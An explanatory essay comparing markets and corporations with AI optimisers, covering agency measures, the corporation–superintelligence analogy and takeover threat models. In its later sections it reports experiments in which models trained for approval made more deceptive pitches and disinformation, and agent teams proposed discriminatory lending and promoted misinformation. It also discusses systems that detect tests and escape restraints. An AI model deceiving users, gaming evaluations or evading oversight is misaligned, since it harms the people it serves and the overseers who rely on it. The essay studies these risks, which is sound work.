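In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that demand can behave in almost any way, even if all consumers are rational. Their results concern excess demand, the amount people want to have minus the amount available. If there are at least as many consumers as goods, excess demand has to satisfy only three conditions. It changes smoothly with prices, it stays the same if all prices double, and the total value of the shortages equals the total value of the surpluses. Some economy of rational consumers produces any pattern that meets these conditions, at least as long as no price is too close to zero.

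These theorems show what is possible but not how common it is. If everyone would spend an extra dollar the same way, total demand does behave like that of one consumer. The economist Werner Hildenbrand looked for regularities in the distribution of income that would make demand fall as prices rise. Anyone who thinks an economy acts like a single mind needs this kind of evidence about that economy.

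### When the market's result is efficient

A market can serve the people in it even if it doesn't behave like a single consumer. Under the conditions of the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

We can prove this for the town. When both goods cost $1, the farmer ends up with 7.5 sacks and 2.5 rolls, and the weaver with 2.5 sacks and 7.5 rolls. Suppose another division would make the farmer better off without hurting the weaver. The farmer's new bundle must cost more than $10, or the farmer would have bought it already. The weaver's must cost at least $10, or the weaver could have bought it and spent the change on a little more of both goods. The two bundles together cost more than $20, but everything in the town is worth exactly $20, so the town cannot supply both.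 The same reasoning works if the weaver is the one made better off, and for any number of people and goods.

The theorem requires that no buyer or seller can influence prices, that people know what they are buying, and that everyone could always benefit from having a little more to spend. It also requires a price for every way in which one person's choices affect another. The lake fails this condition because owners use up their neighbours' clean water without paying for it. If an owner had to pay each of the other 999 farms $1 for the right to pollute, the bill would be $999, the same as the council's charge. Alexander's example of coffee with a hidden toxic pesticide fails the condition that people know what they are buying.

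Efficiency is also a modest standard, since a market in which one person owns nearly everything can meet it. Under stronger assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, in which people with more valuable things to sell generally count for more. This is the best argument that a market maximises something worth having. However, the weights depend on who owns what, so a bad harvest or an inheritance changes what the market maximises. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a market will reach an efficient equilibrium or return to one after a shock, and the market in the town with wheat and cloth may not.

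### Disturbing the system

Nobody has a complete list of the players and payoffs in a real market or ministry, so finding a potential is rarely practical. An observer can instead disturb a system and watch whether it returns to its course. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, used this as the test of an optimising system, and also required that its target states be few compared with the states it can start from. One of his examples is a building crew in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the crew will put them back the next day. Billiard balls fail the test because pushing one changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap fails because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back water that is already outside.

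Suppose a fire destroys a third of a city's bakeries. Bread becomes more expensive, the remaining bakers work longer hours, and new bakeries open until the price is close to the cost of production again. If a temporary subsidy attracts too many bakers, losses later drive some of them out. The price returns to near cost after either disturbance, so this bread market is an optimising system. A price near cost also suits customers fairly well, so this example gives no reason to call the market misaligned.

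The test is easy to pass, though. Even a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes it, so Flint treated optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier would stop the ball on its own, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The bread market is more like the valley with the robot, because bakers can try rye or find a supplier abroad if wheat runs short. But a disturbance can be too large for any system, and a war that destroyed the city's roads and mills might end its bread trade.

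Flint also asked whether we can separate the part of a system that does the optimising from the part it changes. We can with a robot that moves a vase, but not with a tree, because no one part of a tree makes the rest grow. The bread market resembles the tree, since no bakery is in charge. A ministry is closer to the robot, although it can usually replace an official who leaves, while a robot may stop working if a single wire breaks.

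His remaining measure is how easily a small change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different place. On the lake, one new charge reverses the outcome. A ministry may be harder to redirect because officials may have spent their careers on the old goal, even if a minister can announce a new one in a sentence.

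### Changing what actions lead to

A system can also produce a result by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block the water, but it won't adjust if the pipe gets wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The test requires that the system can find out about the change. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired its heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

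This test could show whether a ministry is pursuing its purpose or a proxy for it. Suppose a food ministry inspects restaurants to prevent food poisoning and receives money for each restaurant it visits. Restaurants then become safe, so nearly all food poisoning starts on farms, and the ministry knows this. If it sends its inspectors to farms and accepts a smaller budget, it is adapting to the effect on health. If it keeps them in restaurants, the government can run a second experiment and pay only for farm visits. If the ministry then moves its inspectors, it is adapting to the effect on its budget. If it still doesn't move them, it is not an agent with respect to either goal.

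Under this test, the thousand farm owners on the lake are agents, but the system they form is not. If each farm's waste did $2 of damage to every other farm instead of $1, the farms' combined profit would fall but the owners would not change their behaviour, so nothing in the system adapts to combined profit. The system does not aim at dirty water either, because if filters became free, every owner would switch them on to save the $1 that their own waste costs them, whereas an agent that wanted dirty water would keep them off.

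Whether a market or an organisation maximises anything can depend on how much detail the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues applied their method for identifying agents to an AI system with one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of the system contained two agents and a coarser model contained one, and the researchers considered both models accurate. Similarly, a company could be modelled as one agent by its competitors and as a hundred by its personnel department. The method also merged a person and a robot with the same goal into one agent, which the researchers considered a mistake.

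It is easy to make a similar mistake about a potential game. If each owner on the lake were an employee who earned 299k dollars a month, any move by one person would bring that person the same gain as before. An observer who recorded only who used a filter could not tell the owners from the employees. But the owners would vote for a proposal to make filters compulsory, while the employees would vote against it. To find out whether a group has a common goal, it therefore helps to see what its members do when they can act together.

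### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. To calculate the score, an observer works out how a system with a given goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. The observer then picks the level that best fits the system's actual behaviour and measures how much more accurate the resulting prediction is than random guessing.

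In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese with probability p, its score is

ln 2 + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. One that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69.

To apply this to the food ministry, suppose that each week it can send its inspectors to only one of two towns. One town has more food poisoning, and one, not always the same one, has more newspaper complaints. The stakes are the same every week. If the ministry chooses the town with more poisoning 60% of the time and the town with more complaints 90% of the time, it scores 0.02 for reducing illness and 0.37 for reducing complaints. The goal of reducing complaints predicts its behaviour much better, but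 an observer who did not think to count complaints would conclude that the ministry had hardly any goal.

An organisation can score higher for a proxy than for its purpose while still pursuing that purpose. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a distant result only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high for the intermediate result. If inspections prevent illness only by making kitchens cleaner, the ministry will score at least as high for clean kitchens as for preventing illness, even if its staff care only about people's health.

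Success at an easy task is also weak evidence of a goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal area in a small windy world while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the area, the best possible strategy scored lower for goal-directedness, because more strategies would have succeeded. Likewise, if almost any ministry would have met a target, we can infer little about a particular ministry's aims from its success.

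When all thousand filters are off, the owners' choices together score 693 for maximising P, the highest possible score for a thousand choices between two options. They also score 693 for maximising combined profit, even though they minimise it, because the measure gives reliable minimising the same score as reliable maximising. MacDermott and colleagues noted that one could give a minimising system a negative score instead. That would separate the two goals, but the score of 693 for P would still not mean that anyone wants P to rise.

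The score is also hard to use outside simulations. Calculating it requires trying different strategies in the same environment, and nobody can rerun a country's history with a ministry behaving differently. The score depends on which variables the observer chooses, and a careless choice makes any consistent behaviour count as maximising something.

According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), earlier causal and decision-theoretic definitions of agents covered only individuals. The paper extends the behavioural approach to groups, and counts a group as a collective agent if treating it as one helps to predict what it does. A ministry that reliably carries out its minister's plans could qualify. The board that chose between a hospital, a road and a school would be a poor candidate, because its decision depends on the order of the votes. The lake is also a poor candidate, because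 treating it as an agent that wants dirty water would correctly predict that the filters stay off, but wrongly predict that the owners would fight the $999 charge.

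## Corporations and superintelligences compared

An organisation can meet every criterion for agency and still be no cleverer than the people who work in it. Some writers make the stronger claim that corporations are already superintelligences, or at least slow artificial intelligences. The science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang each presented a version of this claim in December 2017.

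### Slow AI

In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a congress of computer hackers, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated the arrival of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844. Until 1844, founding a company in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament, but from then on anyone could register one for a fee. The law treats a company as a person, and the company can replace any of its employees, including the chief executive.

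Stross thought every company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and an implicit one, which is to bring in revenue. A company without revenue goes bankrupt or is absorbed by a larger one. A car company usually earns money by making good cars, but it can also lobby for roads and laws that favour drivers. Stross described the 1.25 million road deaths each year as a side effect of the drive to sell cars. That puts too much blame on the companies, since drivers also want to travel fast. He credited regulators with seat belts and crumple zones.

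*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) began with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thought such a machine lacked insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He thought corporations lacked it too. The people who run them are capable of insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that technologists who fear superintelligence have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

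Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross, too, thought technology executives were projecting fears about their own businesses onto computers. He didn't expect self-improving, humanlike AI, but he used the history of companies to predict how more ordinary software would behave, such as programs that choose what people see on social media. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, explained the connection by arguing that because companies create, own and manage AI systems, the systems will inherit the companies' objectives. This causal claim could be true even if corporations and AI had nothing else in common.

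Alexander partly agreed with Chiang's essay. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he wrote that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers, so they will be alike in some ways. People at Facebook know that users value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But Alexander rejected the conclusion that fears of AI are therefore misplaced. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes this as proof that such plants will never exist.

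He was also unimpressed by the diagnosis of projection because, he argued, anyone can construct one for any belief. He offered a parody in which Einstein, a superstar who drew resources away from the humanities, imagines stars that suck in everything around them. He also noted that the worry about AI came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up.

Chiang's essay both criticises capitalism and argues that AI is safe, though several readers replied that it does only the first. He accepted that fears of superintelligence were probably sincere, but denied that this made the threat real. He argued that the idea is so vague that a superintelligence could take almost any form, including a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems. One reader answered that if a billion forms are equally likely, thinking that most of them would be safe to live with shows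 a lack of imagination.

Chiang's remarks about insight also count against his conclusion. He found it odd that a machine could solve problems no human could and never question its goal. But by his own account, corporations contain thousands of people who could question the goal, and they pursue it anyway. If so, a system that can reflect will not necessarily act on its conclusions.

### What more people can and cannot do

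Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares the two one ability at a time. (Arbital was a reference site with many pages on AI safety.) Because corporations consist of people, they can do most of what people can, including planning across many fields, understanding the politics around them, and predicting and deceiving other people. They do far better than any individual on work that is easy to divide among many people. For example, no single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company's best.

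Other tasks can't be divided among many people. Arbital's example is a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. It could do little better than let its strongest player choose the moves. If skill at Go follows a bell curve and companies hire without regard to it, the best player among 100 employees will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best among 100,000 about 4.4. The larger company can spend a thousand times as many hours designing aircraft, but its best Go player would probably still lose to the world champion, who is the best of a much larger group. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on each move over the internet.

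According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. A company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, which suggests that investors saw a mistake the company missed. Corporations are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive.

Adding staff also does little to speed up a project once the remaining steps must be done in sequence. Suppose designing an aircraft takes one engineer 1,000 years of thinking, and five of those years are spent on steps that each depend on the one before. Building and testing prototypes takes another three years, however many people help.

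| Designers | Years of thinking | Years of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 engineer | 1,000 | 3 | 1,003 |
| 1,000 engineers | 6.0 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 100,000 engineers | 5.0 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 machines, each as able as an engineer and 100 times as fast | 0.06 | 3 | 3.06 |

Adding the last 99,000 engineers shortens the work by one year. The fast machines reduce the thinking to about three weeks, which no amount of hiring could do, but they still have to wait for the prototypes. Grace (2022) made the same reservation in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, expecting that AI might speed up science enormously where thinking is the main bottleneck, but not in fields such as medicine.

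Grace also questioned how much one clever machine could do alone. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, working on it. An AI system only somewhat cleverer than a person might therefore be much less capable than a large corporation. AI systems would overtake the corporation only by becoming far cleverer or by working in large numbers, and Grace thought they would probably coordinate better than people.

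Companies are also poor at improving their own intelligence. They can retrain employees or buy better software, but they cannot redesign the brains that do most of their thinking. According to Arbital, attempts to make a company more intelligent tend to bog it down in bureaucracy. A program that could rewrite itself would not have this limit. Stross noted that companies were already replacing staff with software.

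### What holds a corporation back

A company's interests often differ from those of its managers, and this protects outsiders. Suppose that sabotaging a rival would earn a company $100 million, but the manager who arranged it would have a one-in-ten chance of going to prison. If the manager owns 0.1% of the shares, the crime is worth $100,000 to them, and most people would refuse. If stock options raise the stake to 5%, it is worth $5 million. O'Reilly blamed such options for the failure of human control over corporations, because they give the people who are supposed to restrain a company the same objective as the company.

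A corporation's employees also restrain it, since they have to live in the world it affects. Tobacco companies did enormous harm, but Arbital doubted that even their employees would agree to be turned into paperclips. This limits the harm a company can do, but the limit is very high. Employees have little personal reason to refuse a plan that hurts only strangers or future generations.

Corporations also face rivals, governments and a public that think as fast as they do. Arbital contrasts this with a machine whose nearest competitor is two months behind. If the machine thought a thousand times as fast as people, its two-month lead would equal 167 years of human thought. However, the competitor might become just as fast before the leader could use its advantage. Grace wrote that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI could run at almost any speed, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs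 evidence that the loop would be fast.

Governments can fall behind companies even though both work at human speed. Stross pointed out that European rules on cookie notices, which warn people that a website is tracking them, arrived in 2011, when other methods of tracking were already common. In 2017, eight years after Uber was founded, the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service, but by then it had spread around the world. If companies can outpace the law, faster systems would presumably do so more easily.

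Another weakness of Arbital's comparison is that it sets corporations as people have observed them against a hypothetical machine. The paperclip maximiser is defined as cooperating perfectly with its copies and being willing to kill everyone for paperclips. Real AI systems may be less single-minded. Grace imagined one that behaves like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable. It would plan and forecast, but it would not look for strange new ways to raise profits, such as manipulating everybody's brains. She thought customers might prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. An AI of this kind would be closer to a corporation than to a paperclip maximiser.

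### Three uses of the analogy

People use the comparison to make the danger from AI believable, to play it down, or to direct attention to corporations instead. These uses depend on different kinds of similarity between corporations and AI.

The analogy can be used to make the danger of misaligned superintelligence believable, because powerful systems already work against people's interests without anyone having planned it. This argument requires corporations and AI to acquire bad objectives in similar ways, as they do when both pursue a proxy, but it doesn't require them to be equally intelligent.

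The argument that people can live with AI because they have lived with corporations depends on similar restraints applying to both, and Arbital finds the largest differences there. The record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone has been able to register a company in Britain for about 180 years. If corporations had posed a constant 1% risk of ending civilisation each year over that time, the chance of surviving this long would be about 16%, so a risk that high is doubtful. But with an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance would be about 84%, so that risk is hard to distinguish from none on this record.

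Chiang used the comparison to direct attention to the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which concerned him far more than a machine waking up. A post titled *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* asks why effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good, don't devote more resources to corporations. Using the comparison this way doesn't require corporations and superintelligences to be similar, because a monopoly does the same harm whether or not a future machine would behave like one.

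Arbital calls this derailing unless the speaker has already shown that superintelligence is harmless or improbable enough. That is too strict, because a person might take AI risk seriously and still think that an extra hour would achieve more on competition law. But to defend that view, they would have to compare the size of each problem and the chances of solving it, and a list of resemblances doesn't help with either. Chiang did argue that superintelligence was remote, because the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, the best Go program of 2017, were of no use in the physical world. An argument like that has to be made again for each new generation of systems.

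### The case for AI risk, applied to corporations

Those who use corporations to make AI risk believable have to explain why corporations have not already destroyed the world. Grace turned this into an objection. She summarised the usual case for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or to its whole future, in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
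2. Their goals will probably be about as bad, for people, as an empty universe.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, quickly or gradually.

Grace then replaced "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations are goal-directed. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goal, and one that cared only about revenue could do great damage once it had enough influence. Corporations also have abilities far beyond those of an individual, and they seek power. The argument seems to imply that they will ruin the future, but most people regard them as a problem that society can manage. Grace concluded that the argument proves too much.

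An objection of this form works only if the conclusion about corporations is false. Someone could accept it and say that corporations are slowly destroying the world, for instance by obstructing action on climate change. But few people who worry about AI say this, and it would leave them without a reason to treat AI as a special danger.

The more common reply is that corporations differ from superhuman AI in important ways. Grace anticipated the objections that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and that they may not be clever or coherent enough. A commenter on the post about multinational corporations similarly argued that corporations and states need people and so have no incentive to get rid of them, that they are full of factions that fail to coordinate, and that other powerful bodies keep them in check.

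Grace answered that the original argument should then mention these differences. Its proponents would have to show not only that AI systems will have slightly wrong goals, but also that these systems will escape the restraints that work on corporations, and how many of those restraints they need to escape.

Two people could agree about every property of AI systems and still disagree widely about the danger because they answer the last question differently. Suppose, for illustration, that superhuman AI has an independent 70% chance of escaping each of the three restraints in the comment. If disaster requires it to escape all three, the probability of disaster is 34%. If escaping any one is enough, the probability is 97%.

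The objection therefore shows that the case for AI risk is incomplete, without refuting it. Grace held roughly this view. She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely.

### What a precedent can establish

The 2026 essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is the fullest recent attempt to argue from past cases. It pairs each of thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical examples, to show that the fears extend patterns that have already caused serious harm. Corporations appear throughout, alongside empires, parasites and cancers.

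The trading firm Knight Capital provides a counterexample to the claim that human supervisors will always be able to stop an automated system in time. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what to switch off.

Precedents are much weaker evidence of how often something happens, because people choose them for their outcome. The essay gives ten examples of hired power that turned against its employer or escaped the employer's control. They include the Praetorian Guard, which auctioned the Roman throne, and Microsoft, which supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computer and ended up controlling the industry's standard. The list omits hired forces that stayed loyal, such as the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes for most of the time since 1506. Ten cases make a rate of 50% if history contains 20 comparable forces, but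 only 0.5% if it contains 2,000. An AI system helped extensively with writing the essay, and such help makes long lists of examples easy to produce, so the length of a list is poor evidence that a pattern is common.

The comparison is also difficult because a superintelligence would be more capable than anything in the corporate examples. Applying a precedent therefore requires knowing whether greater capability would make the same outcome more or less likely. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and made the car run more cleanly during them. Between 2014 and 2017, Uber used a program called Greyball to identify likely regulators and show them cars that did not exist. Telling a test from ordinary use takes skill, so a more capable system would probably be better at it, unless the testers improved just as much.

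Knight Capital's program lost money because it made foolish trades. A more capable system would be less likely to make that mistake, although it could act just as fast. The case therefore supports the worry about speed, but it is not evidence that more capable systems will fail more often. A single well-coordinated system might also have noticed the danger on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded after several companies had each concentrated on their own targets, schedules and costs while nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole.

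The British East India Company came closer than any other corporation to the role of a hostile superintelligence. It began as a trading firm, then raised an army, collected taxes and made laws over large parts of India. Many of the local states could not match its strength, so it had escaped one of the restraints. But it still depended on people and answered to a more powerful government, which took over its territories in 1858. Its history suggests that losing one restraint can be enough for conquest but not for extinction. It cannot show what would happen if all the restraints failed together.

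The essay uses humans and other animals as its example of a very large difference in intelligence. Humans dominate species that are physically stronger, and the essay warns that people could end up in the weaker position. Grace doubted that individual intelligence explains this dominance. Elephants do not rule gnats, and a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. She thought people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. That makes the comparison with animals a poor guide to one isolated machine, but it is still relevant to a large number of machines that could learn from everything people have written and share their own discoveries.

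Some institutions are hard to shut down mainly because people depend on them. Governments have the legal power to close a failing bank, but they often rescue the largest ones because a collapse would freeze credit and spread losses through the economy. An AI system could become equally hard to remove if enough people relied on it, even if it were no smarter than humans. In a small example of this, OpenAI tried to withdraw its model GPT-4o, but users who had grown attached to it or built their work around it protested until the company brought it back.

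## Experiments with AI systems that compete or work as organisations

Researchers can test parts of the analogy directly on AI systems. They can train two copies of a model in different ways, or give the same task to one copy and then to a team of copies. They can't do the same with a company, because nobody can rerun its history under different conditions.

### Selling, campaigning and posting

The computer scientists Batu El and James Zou named their paper *Moloch's bargain* after Alexander's demon. It studies two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou always instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

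El and Zou also simulated the audience, using another model, GPT-4o mini. It played 20 characters, and as each one it read two competing messages, commented on them and picked one. The characters, who included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, were not typical shoppers or voters.

El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two messages from the same source, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winner. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of the messages. They used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

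They then compared each trained model with its untrained version, using GPT-4o to check the messages from both. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive claims. In speeches and posts, it counted any figure that wasn't in the source as disinformation. It also checked speeches for populist slogans and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

El and Zou's headline figures are 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in success and the increases in misbehaviour are measured on different scales. A 6.3% gain in sales means that customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. The misbehaviour figures are relative increases, often from very low rates.

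Only the social media figures come from a single training run. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which increased deception by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deception comes from Llama after text feedback. The election figures come from two different models. The table pairs success and misbehaviour figures from the same run, and all of its runs used text feedback.

| Run | Audience preferred it to the untrained model | Misbehaviour | Before training | After training |
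|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Deceptive claims | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Deceptive claims | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |

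After training, the number of Qwen's posts with unsupported figures rose substantially, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. The number of deceptive pitches by Llama rose from about 23 to about 27. GPT-4o checked these pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 2.54% both before and after training. The 14.0% increase in deceptive pitches comes entirely from the other round.

### How much of the success came from deception

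Unless GPT-4o failed to detect most of the deception, the models succeeded mainly by learning to write more appealing messages, not by giving up honesty as the name "Moloch's bargain" suggests. Even if every additional deceptive pitch from Llama had won over all its customers instead of half of them, the 0.32-percentage-point rise in deception would explain only 0.16 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. The same calculation for Qwen's posts explains at most 1.6 points of a 7.5-point gain.

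A company might therefore be able to keep most of the gain while removing the flagged messages from its training data. El and Zou suggested using such checks during training, but warned that no set of checks would catch everything. GPT-4o's judgments matched human ones on 88 of 100 examples. That is good agreement, but 100 examples are too few to rule out a 1% rate of false alarms. Such a rate would matter when the model flags only 2% or 3% of pitches.

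They also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. The trained models were at least as successful on average, but misbehaviour rose in 13 of 20 comparisons instead of 18. Deceptive pitches and populist slogans became more common with both audiences. With the new audience, however, the frequency of unsupported figures in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts became slightly rarer. The effect of training on a model's honesty therefore seems to depend partly on the audience it learns to please.

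### What a simulated audience cannot show

To test whether real people would respond the same way, El and Zou asked 38 people to compare pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24, so it overstates the certainty. The result is still good evidence that the model became more persuasive, but they did not test whether people would have minded the false claims.

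Neither the participants nor the simulated customers could read reviews or return a product. One pitch invented a silicone case for a watch, and a real buyer would probably notice that the claim was false when the parcel arrived. Suppose a false claim lets a pitch win 56 sales out of 100 instead of 50. If more than about 11% of those buyers return the product, an honest pitch will have more sales after returns. El and Zou acknowledged that real users might punish invented claims, which would reduce misbehaviour.

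This protection is weaker outside shops. One trained model changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80, and few readers of a post would check the number. Voters may wait years for a chance to punish a false speech. El and Zou also pointed out that AI assistants may soon do much of people's shopping. A simulated audience would then represent customers more realistically, and its weaknesses would also exist in the real market.

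### Competition or optimisation for approval

The experiment shows what can happen when developers optimise for approval, which is a case of Goodhart's law, but it does not isolate the effect of competition. The two messages in each comparison came from the same model, and only that model learned during the training. A monopoly could do the same by testing two versions of every advertisement on its customers.

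Competition could still matter because it gives companies a motive to train their models this way. A company that refuses may lose sales to its competitors. To test whether competition does additional harm, researchers could train two models against each other and compare them with a model whose audience rates one message at a time.

Rejection fine-tuning resembles natural selection because it discards losing messages and trains the model to copy winning ones. This gives the model the reliable inheritance that companies lack. But one pass through the training data came nowhere near eliminating honesty, since GPT-4o still found nothing deceptive in more than 96% of pitches. The training was too short to show whether deception would level off or keep rising.

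El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini as a campaign writer, but OpenAI's system rejected the job because it blocks training on election material. The system allowed the same kind of training for sales and social media.

### Teams of agents with a common goal

Developers increasingly divide large tasks among several AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares such teams with single agents running on the same model. The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agents in a team cooperated, so competition between them cannot explain the results.

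In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents worked as a business consultancy. Each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one task, for example, a bank wanted to make more profit from loans. Countrywide Financial had done this by discriminating against minority borrowers. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal.

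The other two tasks were for software teams. In one, they had to recommend 50 articles from a news collection to attract as many views as possible, and false stories in the collection tended to get more views. In the other, they had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

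Seven language models graded the consultancy proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics scale came from Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic publishes and uses in training. For the software tasks, the researchers measured either views and misinformation or cost and missed cases of sepsis. They converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business: team minus single agent, Opus 4.1 | Ethics: team minus single agent, Opus 4.1 | Ethics: team minus single agent, Opus 4.5 |
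|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

In the lending task, the bank said that its most profitable customers were often poor or minority households who extended their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to help the bank target them and suggested fairer loans and financial education. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team recommended concentrating on areas where households earned less than $45,000 and selling loans designed for repeated refinancing. It also proposed keeping records that would help the bank defend itself against regulators. The team's plan scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

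Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in consultancy ethics scores. Human raters, who did not know which system had written each proposal, also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for teams across 74 proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

The business scores are harder to interpret because part of the trade-off is built into them. Under the grading instructions, the models had to check that a proposal had not switched to a "more ethical problem" than the client's, so an agent that offered the bank a fairer kind of lending would lose business points.

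### Why the teams behaved worse

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two causes, one of which was the division of work. Agents with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but an agent that only had to search the web or forecast revenue usually did its part without considering them. If the manager left an ethical constraint out of a subtask, the agent doing that subtask tended to ignore the constraint.

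The other was poor coordination. Some agents objected to a plan by email, but their colleagues ignored them and later stopped writing to them. In the software teams, an agent that had to approve another's code often only ran the existing tests. Team members could leave the checking to each other, while an agent working alone had to consider the whole problem.

Both problems also occur in human organisations, such as the companies on the Deepwater Horizon and the corporate hierarchies that Mowshowitz described. The AI agents had no careers to protect, but those that objected still lost influence over the final proposal.

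One result from the news task may be a programming error. One agent wrote in the team's documentation that the system should minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked an article higher the more likely it was to be false. Of the 50 articles the team recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent. The team attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent 2.7 million. Such an error could occur without any agent preferring misinformation, but it would harm readers as much as a deliberate choice.

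Researchers can find possible causes in transcripts but can't tell from them how much each one contributes. A more direct test would be to write the ethical constraint into every subtask, or require a reply to every objection, and measure how much the gap shrinks. The researchers did try 90 different consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents. Changing the structure or the lines of communication made little difference, while the share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more.

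The choice of model also made a large difference. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. Teams running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not generally behave worse than single agents, because the single agents already had low ethics scores. These results show that a model that behaves well alone can be part of a team that behaves badly, but not that teams always make behaviour worse.

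### When rival AI systems serve the user

Competition might improve behaviour if rival systems are biased in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who consults several AI systems before making a decision. Each provider wants to influence that decision and commits in advance to how its system will answer. The user knows these policies and chooses the best action given everything the systems reveal.

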